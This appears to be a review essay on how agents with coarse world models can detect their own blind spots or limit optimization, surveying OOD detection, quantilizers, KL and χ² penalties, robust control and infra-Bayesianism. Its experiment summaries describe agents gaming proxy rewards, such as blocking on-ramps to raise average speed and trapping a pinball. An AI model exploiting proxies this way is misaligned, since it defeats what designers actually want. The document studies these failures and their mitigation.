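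Detectors can now come close to perfect on images very different from their training data. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 99.6%. But gains on these images don't always carry over to images similar to the training data. In *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a detector based on class averages made large gains on very different images, especially textures, but consistently did worse than the softmax baseline on SSB-hard, a set of similar images. Similar images are the better comparison for a coarse model, because the situations it merges often look alike.

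### When detection is possible at all

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when an algorithm trained only on familiar data can approach the best detector available to it, whatever unfamiliar data it later receives. They prove that this is impossible in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

Detection is not learnable in the islander example because some marker levels occur in both groups. Learnability requires the lowest possible error on a mixture of the two groups to equal the weighted sum of the lowest errors on each group alone. That sum is zero, since a detector that passes everyone makes no errors on the usual patients and one that flags everyone makes no errors on islanders. But if the groups were equally large, even the best threshold would misclassify 16% of patients. The best threshold also depends on how many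 islanders will come, which can't be determined from the training data.

Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection can be unlearnable, because a finite sample leaves gaps and the unfamiliar inputs might lie in any of them. Fang and colleagues also show that if the inputs are bounded and there are finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when each familiar distribution has a single detector that is nearly optimal both for the familiar data and for every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. They conclude that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in content and style, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

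Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider this theory too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They use a weaker definition of learnability, in which the amount of data required may depend on the distribution, and several of the negative results become positive. However, more data can't separate groups that look identical to the detector, as carriers and non-carriers do when the clinic doesn't test for the gene.

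### Whether detectors measure the right thing

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the standard methods have a flaw that better scores can't fix. Confidence measures how strongly a classifier favors one familiar label over the others, and feature distance measures how unusual an input's features are. An input from a new distribution can still receive a confident label and produce ordinary features.

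In one experiment, a network was trained to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, and was then tested on dogs. Feature distance distinguished dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance, because the training task didn't require features that separate cats from dogs. Confidence fails for a different reason, which is that classifiers are also unsure about familiar photographs that contain several objects. The AUROC for separating these photographs from unfamiliar images was only about 60%. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, confidence and similar scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average while accepting 95% of familiar ones.

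Li and colleagues estimated the best that any feature-based detector could do by training a classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images. In a difficult comparison, its AUROC stayed below 0.95 (1 is perfect) even with the largest network they tested. Ordinary detectors did worse because the features that distinguish foreign images aren't known in advance. Selecting the features that best revealed one set of foreign images made other sets harder to detect.

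They also object that density alone can't show whether an input *x* is foreign. A detector needs the ratio *p*(*x* | foreign)/*p*(*x*), and even a perfect estimate of *p*(*x*) leaves the numerator unknown. Training on foreign images can supply some of this information, but it helps mainly with similar images. In their tests, it also reduced accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes with changes such as image noise.

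*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) calls its findings complementary to this critique, but shows that a faulty benchmark can exaggerate the problem. One benchmark included a class from the training data among its "foreign" images. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The critique also applies mainly to models trained only on the familiar classes. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps, which fits the strong results of detectors that use images and text.

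If an agent can predict when its model will be wrong, it may not need to know where an input came from. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated predicting errors as a separate problem and found that softmax confidence distinguished correct from incorrect classifications with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. But the clinic's forecast is the same for every patient, so its confidence can't show which patients A will fail.

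### A detector can miss what the model merges

A detector cannot distinguish two inputs if it scores them using features that are identical for both. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes how a network can map familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the same features and give both high confidence, a problem called feature collapse. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) concludes that feature collapse makes it impossible to detect unfamiliar inputs from high-level features.

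Suppose the clinic's laboratory reports list the gene, but its model's features include only the diagnosis. If every new patient were a carrier, a detector using those features would have an AUROC of 50%. A detector that used the reports and scored carriers as more unusual than other patients would have an AUROC of 87.5%.

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?*, prove a general version. Suppose an input has two independent parts and the training task depends only on the first. A representation that keeps only what the task needs has no information about the second part, so a detector using it can't detect changes in that part. Real networks rarely compress their inputs this completely, so the researchers tested the prediction on photographs of faces. They left some of the seven facial expressions out of training, then tested whether detectors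 could identify those expressions as new. Detectors trained without labels had AUROCs of 46% to 55%, compared with 70.8% for a detector that used the confidence of a classifier trained on the other expressions.

Labels can cause the opposite problem. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves that a classifier trained on one kind of image, such as X-rays, tends to discard the features that identify the image as an X-ray, because they don't help it choose among diagnoses. Models trained on medical images had an FPR@95 of 53% on handwritten digits. With features from a network pretrained on varied images, the FPR@95 fell to 0.9% for images of other kinds but was 79.7% for new classes within the same kind.

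These results show a problem with judging a model only by its current objective. If patients' home addresses don't affect the choice of drug today, an agent can drop them and still cure as many patients, but a detector that uses the model's features then can't detect when patients start coming from somewhere else. The agent can reduce this problem by keeping separate features for detection. *Domain Feature Collapse* does this by first checking the kind of image with pretrained features, then looking for new classes with the classifier's own features. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) instead regularizes the network during training so that unfamiliar inputs keep distinct features. Neither method can restore information that was missing from the inputs.

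### Familiar patients and new ones

Carriers make up a quarter of the original clinic's training data, so a carrier is a familiar input even if the detector uses the gene. The clinic loses ten cures per hundred patients without any change in the population.

Ensemble disagreement doesn't reveal the loss either. Suppose the clinic trains ten models, each on a different thousand patients who took A. Their estimates of A's cure rate typically vary by only about 1.4 percentage points around 72.5%. They agree just as closely about a carrier, whose actual chance is 20%, because none of them has the gene as an input. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* warns that disagreement can also miss errors when ensemble members have learned highly correlated solutions. Even when the inputs contain the relevant information, disagreement can be a weak signal. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble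 Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that it detected unfamiliar inputs poorly for ImageNet. Li and colleagues add that training on more data of the familiar kind makes the members agree more, including on unfamiliar inputs.

Detection can help if a recorded variable changes along with the missing one. Suppose 60% of the islanders carry the gene, and that within each population the blood marker is unrelated to it. A cures 48% of islanders and B cures 60%. If the agent gives B to everyone its detector flags, it cures about 56% of islanders but 0.6 fewer per hundred usual patients. A doctor who knew which islanders carried the gene would cure 72%. The detector therefore closes about a third of the gap between 48% and 72%, although it doesn't identify the gene.

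But if carriers became more common among the local patients and the marker didn't change, the agent would get no more alarms than before. And if only 25% of islanders were carriers, the same alarms would lead it to give B to people who would do better on A on average, and eight fewer islanders per hundred would be cured.

### Warnings inside world models

Robotics researchers have begun to use these scores to decide when a robot should stop trusting its world model. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a system for models that predict in a latent space, which is a compressed description of what the robot observes. In one example, a simulated car drives into a region the training data didn't cover, and the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place. The predicted state looks familiar,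 so a detector that checked only that state could miss the error.

UNISafe instead checks whether the transition is unfamiliar. An ensemble of models predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the system measures how much the predictions disagree after removing the models' own estimates of random noise. It uses conformal prediction to set a threshold for this disagreement and counts any transition above it as a failure. It then works out which states would make a failure unavoidable and switches to a fallback policy before the robot reaches them.

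Seo and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of three while keeping the top one on the stack. They ran 1,000 random starting positions:

| Safety filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and disagreement (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
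| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The last filter didn't separate disagreement from ordinary noise. It prevented slightly more failures than UNISafe, but often stopped the robot from finishing. On a real robot playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked over the tower. UNISafe prevented more collapses than the filter for known failures. The researchers caution that a model's predictions can still be wrong for transitions that the detector accepts.

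Yu and colleagues found one way this can happen, which closely resembles a merged cell. They trained a world model on recordings of a simulated vehicle that never hit an obstacle. Near the obstacle, the recordings contained many positions but little variety in steering, because only some steering choices were safe there. The model learned to predict nearly the same next state for different steering commands. As the researchers moved the steering further from the recorded commands, the average nearest-neighbor score stayed below the alarm threshold while the prediction errors grew. The ensemble's members sometimes disagreed less, because they shared the same error.

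They also derive a condition under which a detector must miss such errors. Let *d* be the distance between a new command and a recorded one. Suppose the true next state changes by at least *md*, but the predicted state changes by at most *Ld*, where *L* is smaller than *m*. If the prediction for the recorded command has an error of ε₀, the error for the new command is at least (*m* − *L*)*d* − ε₀. The detector's score rises by at most *KLd*, where *K* is its sensitivity to changes in the predicted state. If the recorded command scores γ below the threshold, the detector therefore accepts every new command within a distance of γ/(*KL*) from it.

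For example, let *m* = 1, *L* = 0.1, *K* = 1, ε₀ = 0.05 and γ = 0.2. If these bounds hold for all commands up to a distance of 2, then every command between 0.5 and 2 away has a prediction error above 0.4 but raises no alarm. If *L* were zero, the model wouldn't distinguish between the commands' effects at all, and the score would never rise. Yu and colleagues address this by training the model to respond more to commands in regions with plenty of data. This improved detection and made planning safer in simulations and on a real robot, but it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for untried commands.

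*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested planners on navigation and on moving a cube with a robot arm, and found that no score reliably distinguished failed plans from successful ones. A later section considers how the planner's search contributes to this difficulty.

Agents also respond to warnings in different ways. In *PLUME* (2026), a robot hand stops when its model assigns too low an average likelihood to the planned movements. The designers can tune the threshold by running trials in which the hand doesn't stop, then checking which value would have worked best. *MEND* (2026) uses a density score to correct implausible predictions, and *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) corrects plans when a robot's controls no longer have their usual effects. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) compares the outcome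 with the prediction, so the robot gets its warning only after it has acted.

Other robots ask for help. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes ThriftyDAgger, which calls a person when the policies in an ensemble disagree or when the robot estimates a high risk of failure. Ten participants played a memory-card game while supervising simulated robots that inserted pegs. Compared with the next-best methods, ThriftyDAgger improved the robots' performance and the participants' game results, and it interrupted the participants less. Asking can also give an agent information it lacks. If the clinic's agent stopped or planned again with the same model, it still wouldn't know who carries the gene, but if it asked a doctor, the doctor could order a test.

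## The view that optimization should be limited whether or not a test is passed

When each patient visits only once, the clinic's model makes correct forecasts and a detector finds nothing to flag, even though the model groups together patients who need different drugs. On the fourth view, an agent should expect its model to have faults like this that it can't find. The agent should therefore choose actions by a rule that limits the damage such faults can do, even after its model has passed every test.

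These rules deal with the risk that merging makes an action turn out far worse than the model predicts. That is more dangerous than the clinic's loss of ten cures per hundred, which the rules don't recover because "A for everyone" is already the best policy that ignores the gene.

Suppose doctors use 1,000 dosing schedules equally often, and the model's predicted cure rates for them are spread evenly from 50% to 80%. One schedule damages the liver of every patient who takes it. The model records only whether the disease is gone, so it does not distinguish healthy patients from those with liver damage. An agent that maximizes always uses the schedule with the highest predicted cure rate, which may be the harmful one.

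### Sampling from the best trusted actions

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an alternative called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. The designer supplies a distribution of actions that seems safe, such as what people usually do. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction *q*. With *q* = 0.1, the clinic's agent picks at random from the 100 schedules with the highest predicted cure rates.

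The guarantee follows in two steps. Let γ(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the trusted distribution. The quantilizer discards the worst actions and scales up the probabilities of the rest, so it takes *a* with probability *P*(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/*q*. For any hidden cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative, multiplying by the cost and adding up gives

Σₐ *P*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σₐ γ(*a*) *c*(*a*).

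The agent's expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution, even if the agent doesn't know what the harm is. If liver damage counts as one lost cure, the doctors' expected hidden harm is 0.001 per patient. With *q* = 0.1, the agent's is at most 0.01.

No rule with the same guarantee for every possible cost achieves higher expected utility than a quantilizer. If a rule took some action *a* with probability above γ(*a*)/*q*, a cost that fell only on that action would break the guarantee. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility under this cap by giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows.

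A smaller *q* improves the predicted result but weakens the guarantee:

| *q* | Predicted cures per 100 patients | Largest hidden loss | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the doctors) | 65.0 | 0.1 | 64.9 |
| 0.1 | 78.5 | 1 | 77.5 |
| 0.01 | 79.9 | 10 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 (maximize) | 80.0 | 100 | −20.0 |

The guarantee is best when *q* is about 0.08. If liver damage counted as much as a hundred lost cures, the best *q* would be about 0.8, and the agent would do little more than copy the doctors.

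All of this depends on the trusted distribution being safe, and a coarse model can make a safe distribution worse. The doctor who knows the gene gives A to 75% of patients and B to 25%, and cures 82.5%. An agent that copies these proportions without knowing the gene gives some patients the wrong drug and cures only 69.4%, which is worse than giving everyone A.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that hidden benefits also weaken the guarantee. The trusted actions may have hidden harms and benefits that nearly cancel out, and the quantilizer may keep the harms but lose the benefits. If the trusted distribution has an average hidden loss of at most *k*, and no action has a hidden benefit above *c*, the quantilizer's hidden loss can be as large as *k*/*q* + *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, quantilizing provides no guarantee.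 With *k* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.1, allowing hidden benefits of up to 0.01 raises the maximum hidden loss from 0.01 to 0.10.

Harm also adds up over repeated choices. Among 1,000 patients, the doctors would harm one on average and the agent up to ten. The problem is worse if the harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose each patient takes three schedules in turn and one particular sequence is fatal. The doctors choose that sequence once in a billion times. An agent that quantilizes each choice separately could choose it once in a million times, so its risk is 1,000 times theirs rather than ten times. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, but it represents the hidden harm as a penalty at each step, so it doesn't cover harm that arises only from combinations.

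Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with misleading objectives. In one, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, so an agent maximizing the reward fell over. In another, a pinball agent raised its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers trained on the best of people's recorded attempts did better than the maximizing agent in all three tasks. But only one quantilizer, with *q* = 0.01 in the hopping task, clearly did better than imitating all the attempts. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. In theory, pinball had seemed the best case for quantilizers, since it was the only task where the guarantee applied.

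*When to use quantilization* adds that quantilization makes sense only where doing slightly better than people is enough and people have put everything important into either the objective or their own behavior.

### Staying close to a reference policy

A quantilizer caps how much more often the agent may take each action than a reference policy would. Many systems instead subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the agent's behavior moves away from the reference policy. Developers of language models do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a learned estimate of people's ratings. The penalty is usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the reference policy.

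Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study when such a penalty protects the true objective. They assume the agent optimizes a proxy reward that has a correlation of *r* with the true reward under the reference policy's behavior. The predicted value from a coarse model is a proxy in this sense. They prove that, if the agent never does anything the reference policy never does,

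true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²)χ²))/*r*.

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. χ² measures how far the agent's behavior has moved from the reference policy. It is the frequency of each situation and action under the agent's policy divided by its frequency under the reference policy, averaged over the situations and actions the agent encounters, minus one.

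The 0.1-quantilizer in the dosing example uses each of its 100 schedules ten times as often as the doctors do, so χ² = 9. Its predicted cure rate is 1.56 standard deviations above theirs. If *r* = 0.9, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.28 standard deviations. If *r* = 0.8, the penalty term is 1.8 and the formula does not guarantee any gain.

The theorem concerns the situations an agent reaches as well as its actions, and this matters in longer tasks. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy reward put too much weight on the price of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared limits on actions alone with limits on situations and actions together. Each number in the table is the median true reward over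 five runs, and higher is better:

| Task | Reference policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

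In the traffic task, the unlimited agent controlled a few cars and was rewarded for average speed. It raised the average by blocking the on-ramps, leaving drivers there waiting indefinitely. In a fifth task, RLHF, limiting situations is equivalent to limiting actions. The reference policy scored 16.37, the unlimited agent 9.16, and the agents with KL and χ² limits 16.81 and 16.94. These results use the best of several penalty strengths for each method. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have trouble choosing the strength this way.

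The KL penalty restricts rare actions less than a χ² penalty does. Suppose the reference policy takes some action once in a billion times, and the agent takes it 1% of the time. The KL divergence is only about 0.15, but χ² is about 100,000. A 0.1-quantilizer could take the action at most once in a hundred million times. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this weakness can make the KL penalty useless. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are not rare enough, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward under the penalty while being no more useful than the reference policy. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future ones might not.

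The reference policy may also be only an imitation of the policy people trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that staying close to a Bayesian imitation of a trusted policy doesn't ensure staying close to the trusted policy itself. For example, an imitator that has seen a doctor make 1,000 prescriptions, none for a certain drug combination, might still give that combination a probability of about one in a thousand. A 0.1-quantilizer based on this imitator could prescribe it to one patient in a hundred, although the doctor never would.

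A limit on departure from the reference policy restricts useful changes along with harmful ones. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this objection to the KL penalty and instead steers training toward policies for which the proxy reward is likely to be accurate.

### Pessimism where records are sparse

An agent that has to plan from fixed records can also be cautious by ranking actions on the low end of their plausible values. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 records each for A and B, and has tried a new drug, C, on five patients, all of whom recovered. C has the highest observed cure rate, but the lower 95% confidence limits are about 70% for A, 57% for B and 55% for C, so a pessimistic agent chooses A.

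This protects the agent from relying on five lucky patients, but it does nothing about the gene, because more records don't reduce the loss from merging. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly distinguish their own problem, where the reward is wrong, from planning from fixed data, where the data don't cover every case.

Pessimism can still make a limit on behavior unnecessary when the main problem is overestimated rewards. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) adjusts a reward model so that it doesn't overrate unfamiliar responses. The adjusted model could be optimized without a KL penalty, whereas the original gave poor results without one.

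### Preparing for the worst nearby model

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, drawing on control theory, developed a rule for decision makers who have a model but doubt it. The agent imagines that an opponent may replace its model *q* with another model *p*, but pays a price that grows with the distance between them. The agent gives each action the value

min*ₚ* [expected utility under *p* + λ D(*p*‖*q*)],

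and picks the action with the highest value. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A small λ makes it cheap for the opponent to change the model, so it represents a strong fear that the model is wrong.

Suppose the clinic has a third treatment that gives every patient a partial recovery worth 0.6 of a cure. With λ = 1, the value of A falls from 0.725 to 0.613, so the agent still prefers A. With λ = 0.5, it falls to 0.493, and the agent switches to the third treatment.

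Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, extend this rule to agents with several models and show which principles of choice lead to it. They first rank one action above another only if it has the higher value whichever of the agent's models serves as the starting point. This leaves many pairs unranked, so they complete the ranking by judging each action by its lowest value across the models. An agent that doesn't fear misspecification still considers the worst model in its own set, but ignores models outside that set.

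However, the alternative models all use the same set of events, so if that set leaves out the gene, every alternative model does too, however far the agent looks. The agent can consider models in which A cures only 48% of patients, but it can't consider giving A to non-carriers and B to carriers. It also still chooses A over B, because A has the higher value for every λ. With λ = 1, for example, their values fall to 0.613 and 0.477.

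Unforeseen harms are also a problem. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite for any model that gives a positive probability to something the agent's own model treats as impossible. The rule doesn't account for liver damage if the agent's model gives it zero probability or doesn't list it as an outcome at all.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which no hypothesis has to describe the whole world. Each hypothesis gives a set of possible outcome distributions for each action, and an opponent may choose any distribution from the set each time the agent acts. For example, a hypothesis about traffic can include the laws of motion without predicting what each driver will do.

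*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) compares an agent's results with the best result that its true hypothesis can guarantee. It gives conditions under which the average shortfall per decision goes to zero. When several hypotheses are true at once, the agent does at least about as well as the most favorable one guarantees.

Suppose the share of carriers in the clinic changes from month to month but never exceeds 30%. Any model with a fixed cure rate for A is then false. Under the partial hypothesis that carriers never exceed 60%, A is guaranteed to cure only 48% of patients, so B is the safer choice, with 60%. A's guarantee rises to 69% under the hypothesis that carriers never exceed 30%. Both hypotheses are true, so an agent that learns in this way must eventually cure about 69% or more, even though neither hypothesis predicts next month's share.

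This assumption is weaker than requiring a completely correct model, but at least one partial hypothesis still has to be true. If the share of carriers sometimes reached 50% and the only hypothesis had a limit of 30%, the guarantee would not apply. The benchmark also depends on the actions in the hypotheses. If none of them allows treatment by gene, the agent can meet its guarantee and still lose ten cures per hundred.

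Recent work has begun to show when this kind of learning is practical:

- Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, considers a learner that predicts a set of possible outcomes. A prediction is a mistake if the real outcome falls outside the set, or if the set includes an outcome that the true hypothesis rules out. Over *N* predictions, the best achievable number of mistakes either stays constant or grows roughly in proportion to √*N* or *N*, depending on the hypotheses.
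- The general method of Appel and Kosoy is not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give an efficient algorithm for a special case in which each hypothesis limits average outcomes by linear equations. Its total shortfall over *T* decisions grows roughly as √*T*. They also prove that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard.

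Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm doesn't need to find every distinction in the true hypothesis. If the opponent never uses some outcomes that the hypothesis allows, the agent can't learn about them, but this doesn't raise its shortfall.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working agent of this kind. It chose repeatedly between two options that paid 1 with probability 0.7 or 0.3. In risky worlds, the better-paying option also had a chance of losing 1,000. The agent assigned no probability to being in a risky world and chose the option with the best worst case. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that maximized expected reward:

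| Worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage came entirely from cases where the Bayesian agent had the wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was the same as if it had chosen the worse option 99 times. In another experiment, it knew only that the first option gave a reward 30% to 70% of the time and the second 40% to 80%. It always chose the second, and would have kept doing so however often the first did better, because an opponent could have been making the first look attractive.

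### Acting without a best option

All of the rules so far use the model to choose an action. *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) questions how much weight a model's optimum deserves. It distinguishes quantities in a model from quantities in the real world, and argues that decisions are more robust when they rest on the best estimates of real quantities than on an optimum from an imperfect simulation. The published version also aims to explain why today's models can't answer a given question, which is sometimes the most useful result.

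They propose two ways out of model-land. Thompson (2025), in *Escape from Model Land*, lists these as checking the model against past data and judging whether its assumptions will continue to hold. Data can support a model in situations similar to past ones. Beyond those, confidence depends on expert judgment about the assumptions. The clinic's model passes the first check, but a doctor who knows that genes often affect how people respond to drugs could still question its assumption that all patients are alike. That doubt is a reason to look for a difference between patients, but it is no guide to what the clinic should do until someone finds one.

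A more radical position is that an agent with a coarse model may have no reason to prefer either of two actions. Anthony DiGiovanni defended this in 2025 for people who want to do the most good for everyone, counting all the consequences of their actions. People can describe these consequences only in broad terms, and each description covers many possible worlds of very different value. DiGiovanni argues that there are many reasonable ways to value such a description and that none is uniquely correct, so an action's expected value is a range. If one action is better on some reasonable valuations and worse on others, neither ranks above the other. As *Cluelessness* restates the argument, we have reason to prefer an action only if we can expect an idealized version of ourselves to judge its total consequences better, and our understanding may be too coarse to support that expectation.

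DiGiovanni's approach differs from worst-case rules. Suppose the clinic's agent knows only that between 10% and 60% of patients are carriers, so A cures between 48% and 83% of patients, and B cures 60%. A worst-case rule chooses B. On DiGiovanni's approach, if nothing favors one share of carriers over another, the agent has no reason based on cures to prefer either drug. It could still reject a drug that always cured five percentage points fewer patients than A, because that drug would be worse for every share of carriers. The clinic could settle the question by testing for the gene, but nobody can observe all the future consequences of an action.

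One reply is that it's unclear where the line falls between understanding a decision well enough to trust a best guess and understanding it too coarsely. In at least some artificial cases, a person is justified in thinking that one action does more good, so the argument can't apply to every decision. Another reply rejects the requirement about idealized judgment, because there are other plausible accounts of what makes a comparison between actions impartial, and some of them allow a ranking. Both replies dispute whether an agent has to suspend judgment when a coarse model's ranking is unreliable, but neither shows that the ranking is reliable.

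### What caution costs when the model is adequate

When the model was good enough all along, how much benefit an agent gives up by limiting optimization depends on how the benefit is spread across its options. The loss can be small, contrary to the objection that limiting optimization gives up most of the benefit. For example, if none of the 1,000 dosing schedules is harmful, the best schedule cures 15 more patients per hundred than the doctors do on average, and the 0.1-quantilizer cures 13.5 more, which is 90% of the gain.

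But if one schedule cured 80% and all the others cured 50%, the quantilizer would use the best one only 1% of the time and would cure 50.3%, losing almost the entire gain. The cap that protects patients from a rare harmful action also keeps the agent from relying on a rare excellent one. The objection is therefore serious for an agent that people hope will find unusual solutions.

The experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues show a similar range, although their proxies were faulty. The best limited agent achieved 84% of the available improvement over the reference policy in the traffic task and 86% in the glucose task, but only 21% in the pandemic task. In the tomato-watering task, it did better than the agent trained on the true reward. The agent without a limit did worse than the reference policy in all four tasks.

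In the experiment by Aryal and colleagues, caution reduced reward by about 39 units when the Bayesian agent's prior was right and the world was probably safe. It increased reward by 600 when the prior was badly wrong and the world was probably risky. If these medians are typical and those are the only two cases, caution gives a higher expected reward when the second case has a probability above about 6%. An agent that could estimate this probability reliably wouldn't need a worst-case rule, but one that can't may still accept the loss of reward when a mistake would be disastrous.

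The agent can also relax its limit as its model improves. In Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem, the appropriate penalty is proportional to √(1 − *r*²), which is 0.44 when the correlation *r* is 0.9, 0.14 when it is 0.99, and zero when the proxy is perfect. Tests would then help decide how strong the limit should be. But the agent has to estimate the correlation from what it records. If the clinic's agent counts cures but never checks for liver damage, it could find a correlation of 1 between its predictions and its results, and remove the limit that protects its patients.

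## Can an agent's own experience reveal a distinction it does not draw?

The case for permanent caution is strongest if an agent can't find the faults in its model from its own experience. McCallum's algorithms and the λ-discrepancy show that an agent can sometimes find them, because merged states may leave traces in rewards and history, but an agent in the clinic with one visit per patient can't. Huang quantifies this difference by calculating the lowest error rate that any test can reach.

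### When the records look the same either way

Suppose an agent has to judge from its records whether its abstraction is adequate, meaning that its aliasing regret is zero. It has a complete list of the environments it might be in, and it knows whether the abstraction is adequate in each, but not which one it is in. Let *P* be the distribution of its records if the abstraction is adequate and *Q* the distribution if it is not. The total variation distance between them is

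TV = max over *B* of |*P*(*B*) − *Q*(*B*)|,

where *B* can be any set of possible records. TV is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if no record could come from both.

A test is a set *B* of records that lead the agent to reject its abstraction. It wrongly rejects an adequate abstraction with probability *P*(*B*) and wrongly passes an inadequate one with probability 1 − *Q*(*B*). These two error probabilities add up to 1 − (*Q*(*B*) − *P*(*B*)), which is at least 1 − TV, so at least one of them is (1 − TV)/2 or more. If the abstraction is equally likely to be adequate or inadequate beforehand, the lowest possible average error rate is (1 − TV)/2, which the agent achieves by choosing whichever answer makes its records more probable.

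Suppose the agent knows it is in either the original clinic or the second one, where the gene doesn't matter. If each patient visits once, TV is 0, so every test is wrong half the time, however many patients the clinic treats. If a single patient takes drug A twice, TV is 0.18 and the best test is wrong 41% of the time. With 45 such patients, the best test is wrong about one time in fifteen.

Huang's own example, put in clinical terms, has two kinds of patient that look the same. The agent records that a patient came and which drug it prescribed, but not the result of the treatment. In one environment, each kind of patient needs a different drug, while in the other, the same drug is best for everybody. If the agent prescribes the same way in both, its records have the same distribution, because the environments differ only in losses it never sees.

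The agent's prior beliefs can lower the error rate without using the records. An agent that is rightly 90% sure of its abstraction would be wrong only 10% of the time if it always passed the abstraction. But if TV is 0, no test of the records could do better.

Huang gives three conditions under which an agent may be able to judge its abstraction:

- The agent already knows which environment it is in, so it can calculate the aliasing regret directly.
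- The records include losses, and the agent can work out what it would have lost by acting differently.
- The abstraction merges nothing, so there is no aliasing regret to find.

Huang cautions that recording losses may not be enough. The agent in the clinic example sees who recovers, but with one visit per patient it still can't tell the two clinics apart. Even knowing how each patient would have responded to both drugs might not help. Drug B cures 60% of carriers and 60% of non-carriers, so it would cure 60% of the patients whom drug A fails to cure, just as in the second clinic.

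Changing the world does not by itself prevent an agent from judging its abstraction. Huang's research began with the conjecture that no agent in a finite world could judge its abstraction if its actions changed the world, but a counterexample refutes this. The world has two states, and the agent has to choose the action that matches the current state. Doing so always switches the world to the other state. Because the agent sees the state and knows the rules, it can work out that its abstraction loses nothing, even though it changes the world at every step.

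### What an outside check is worth

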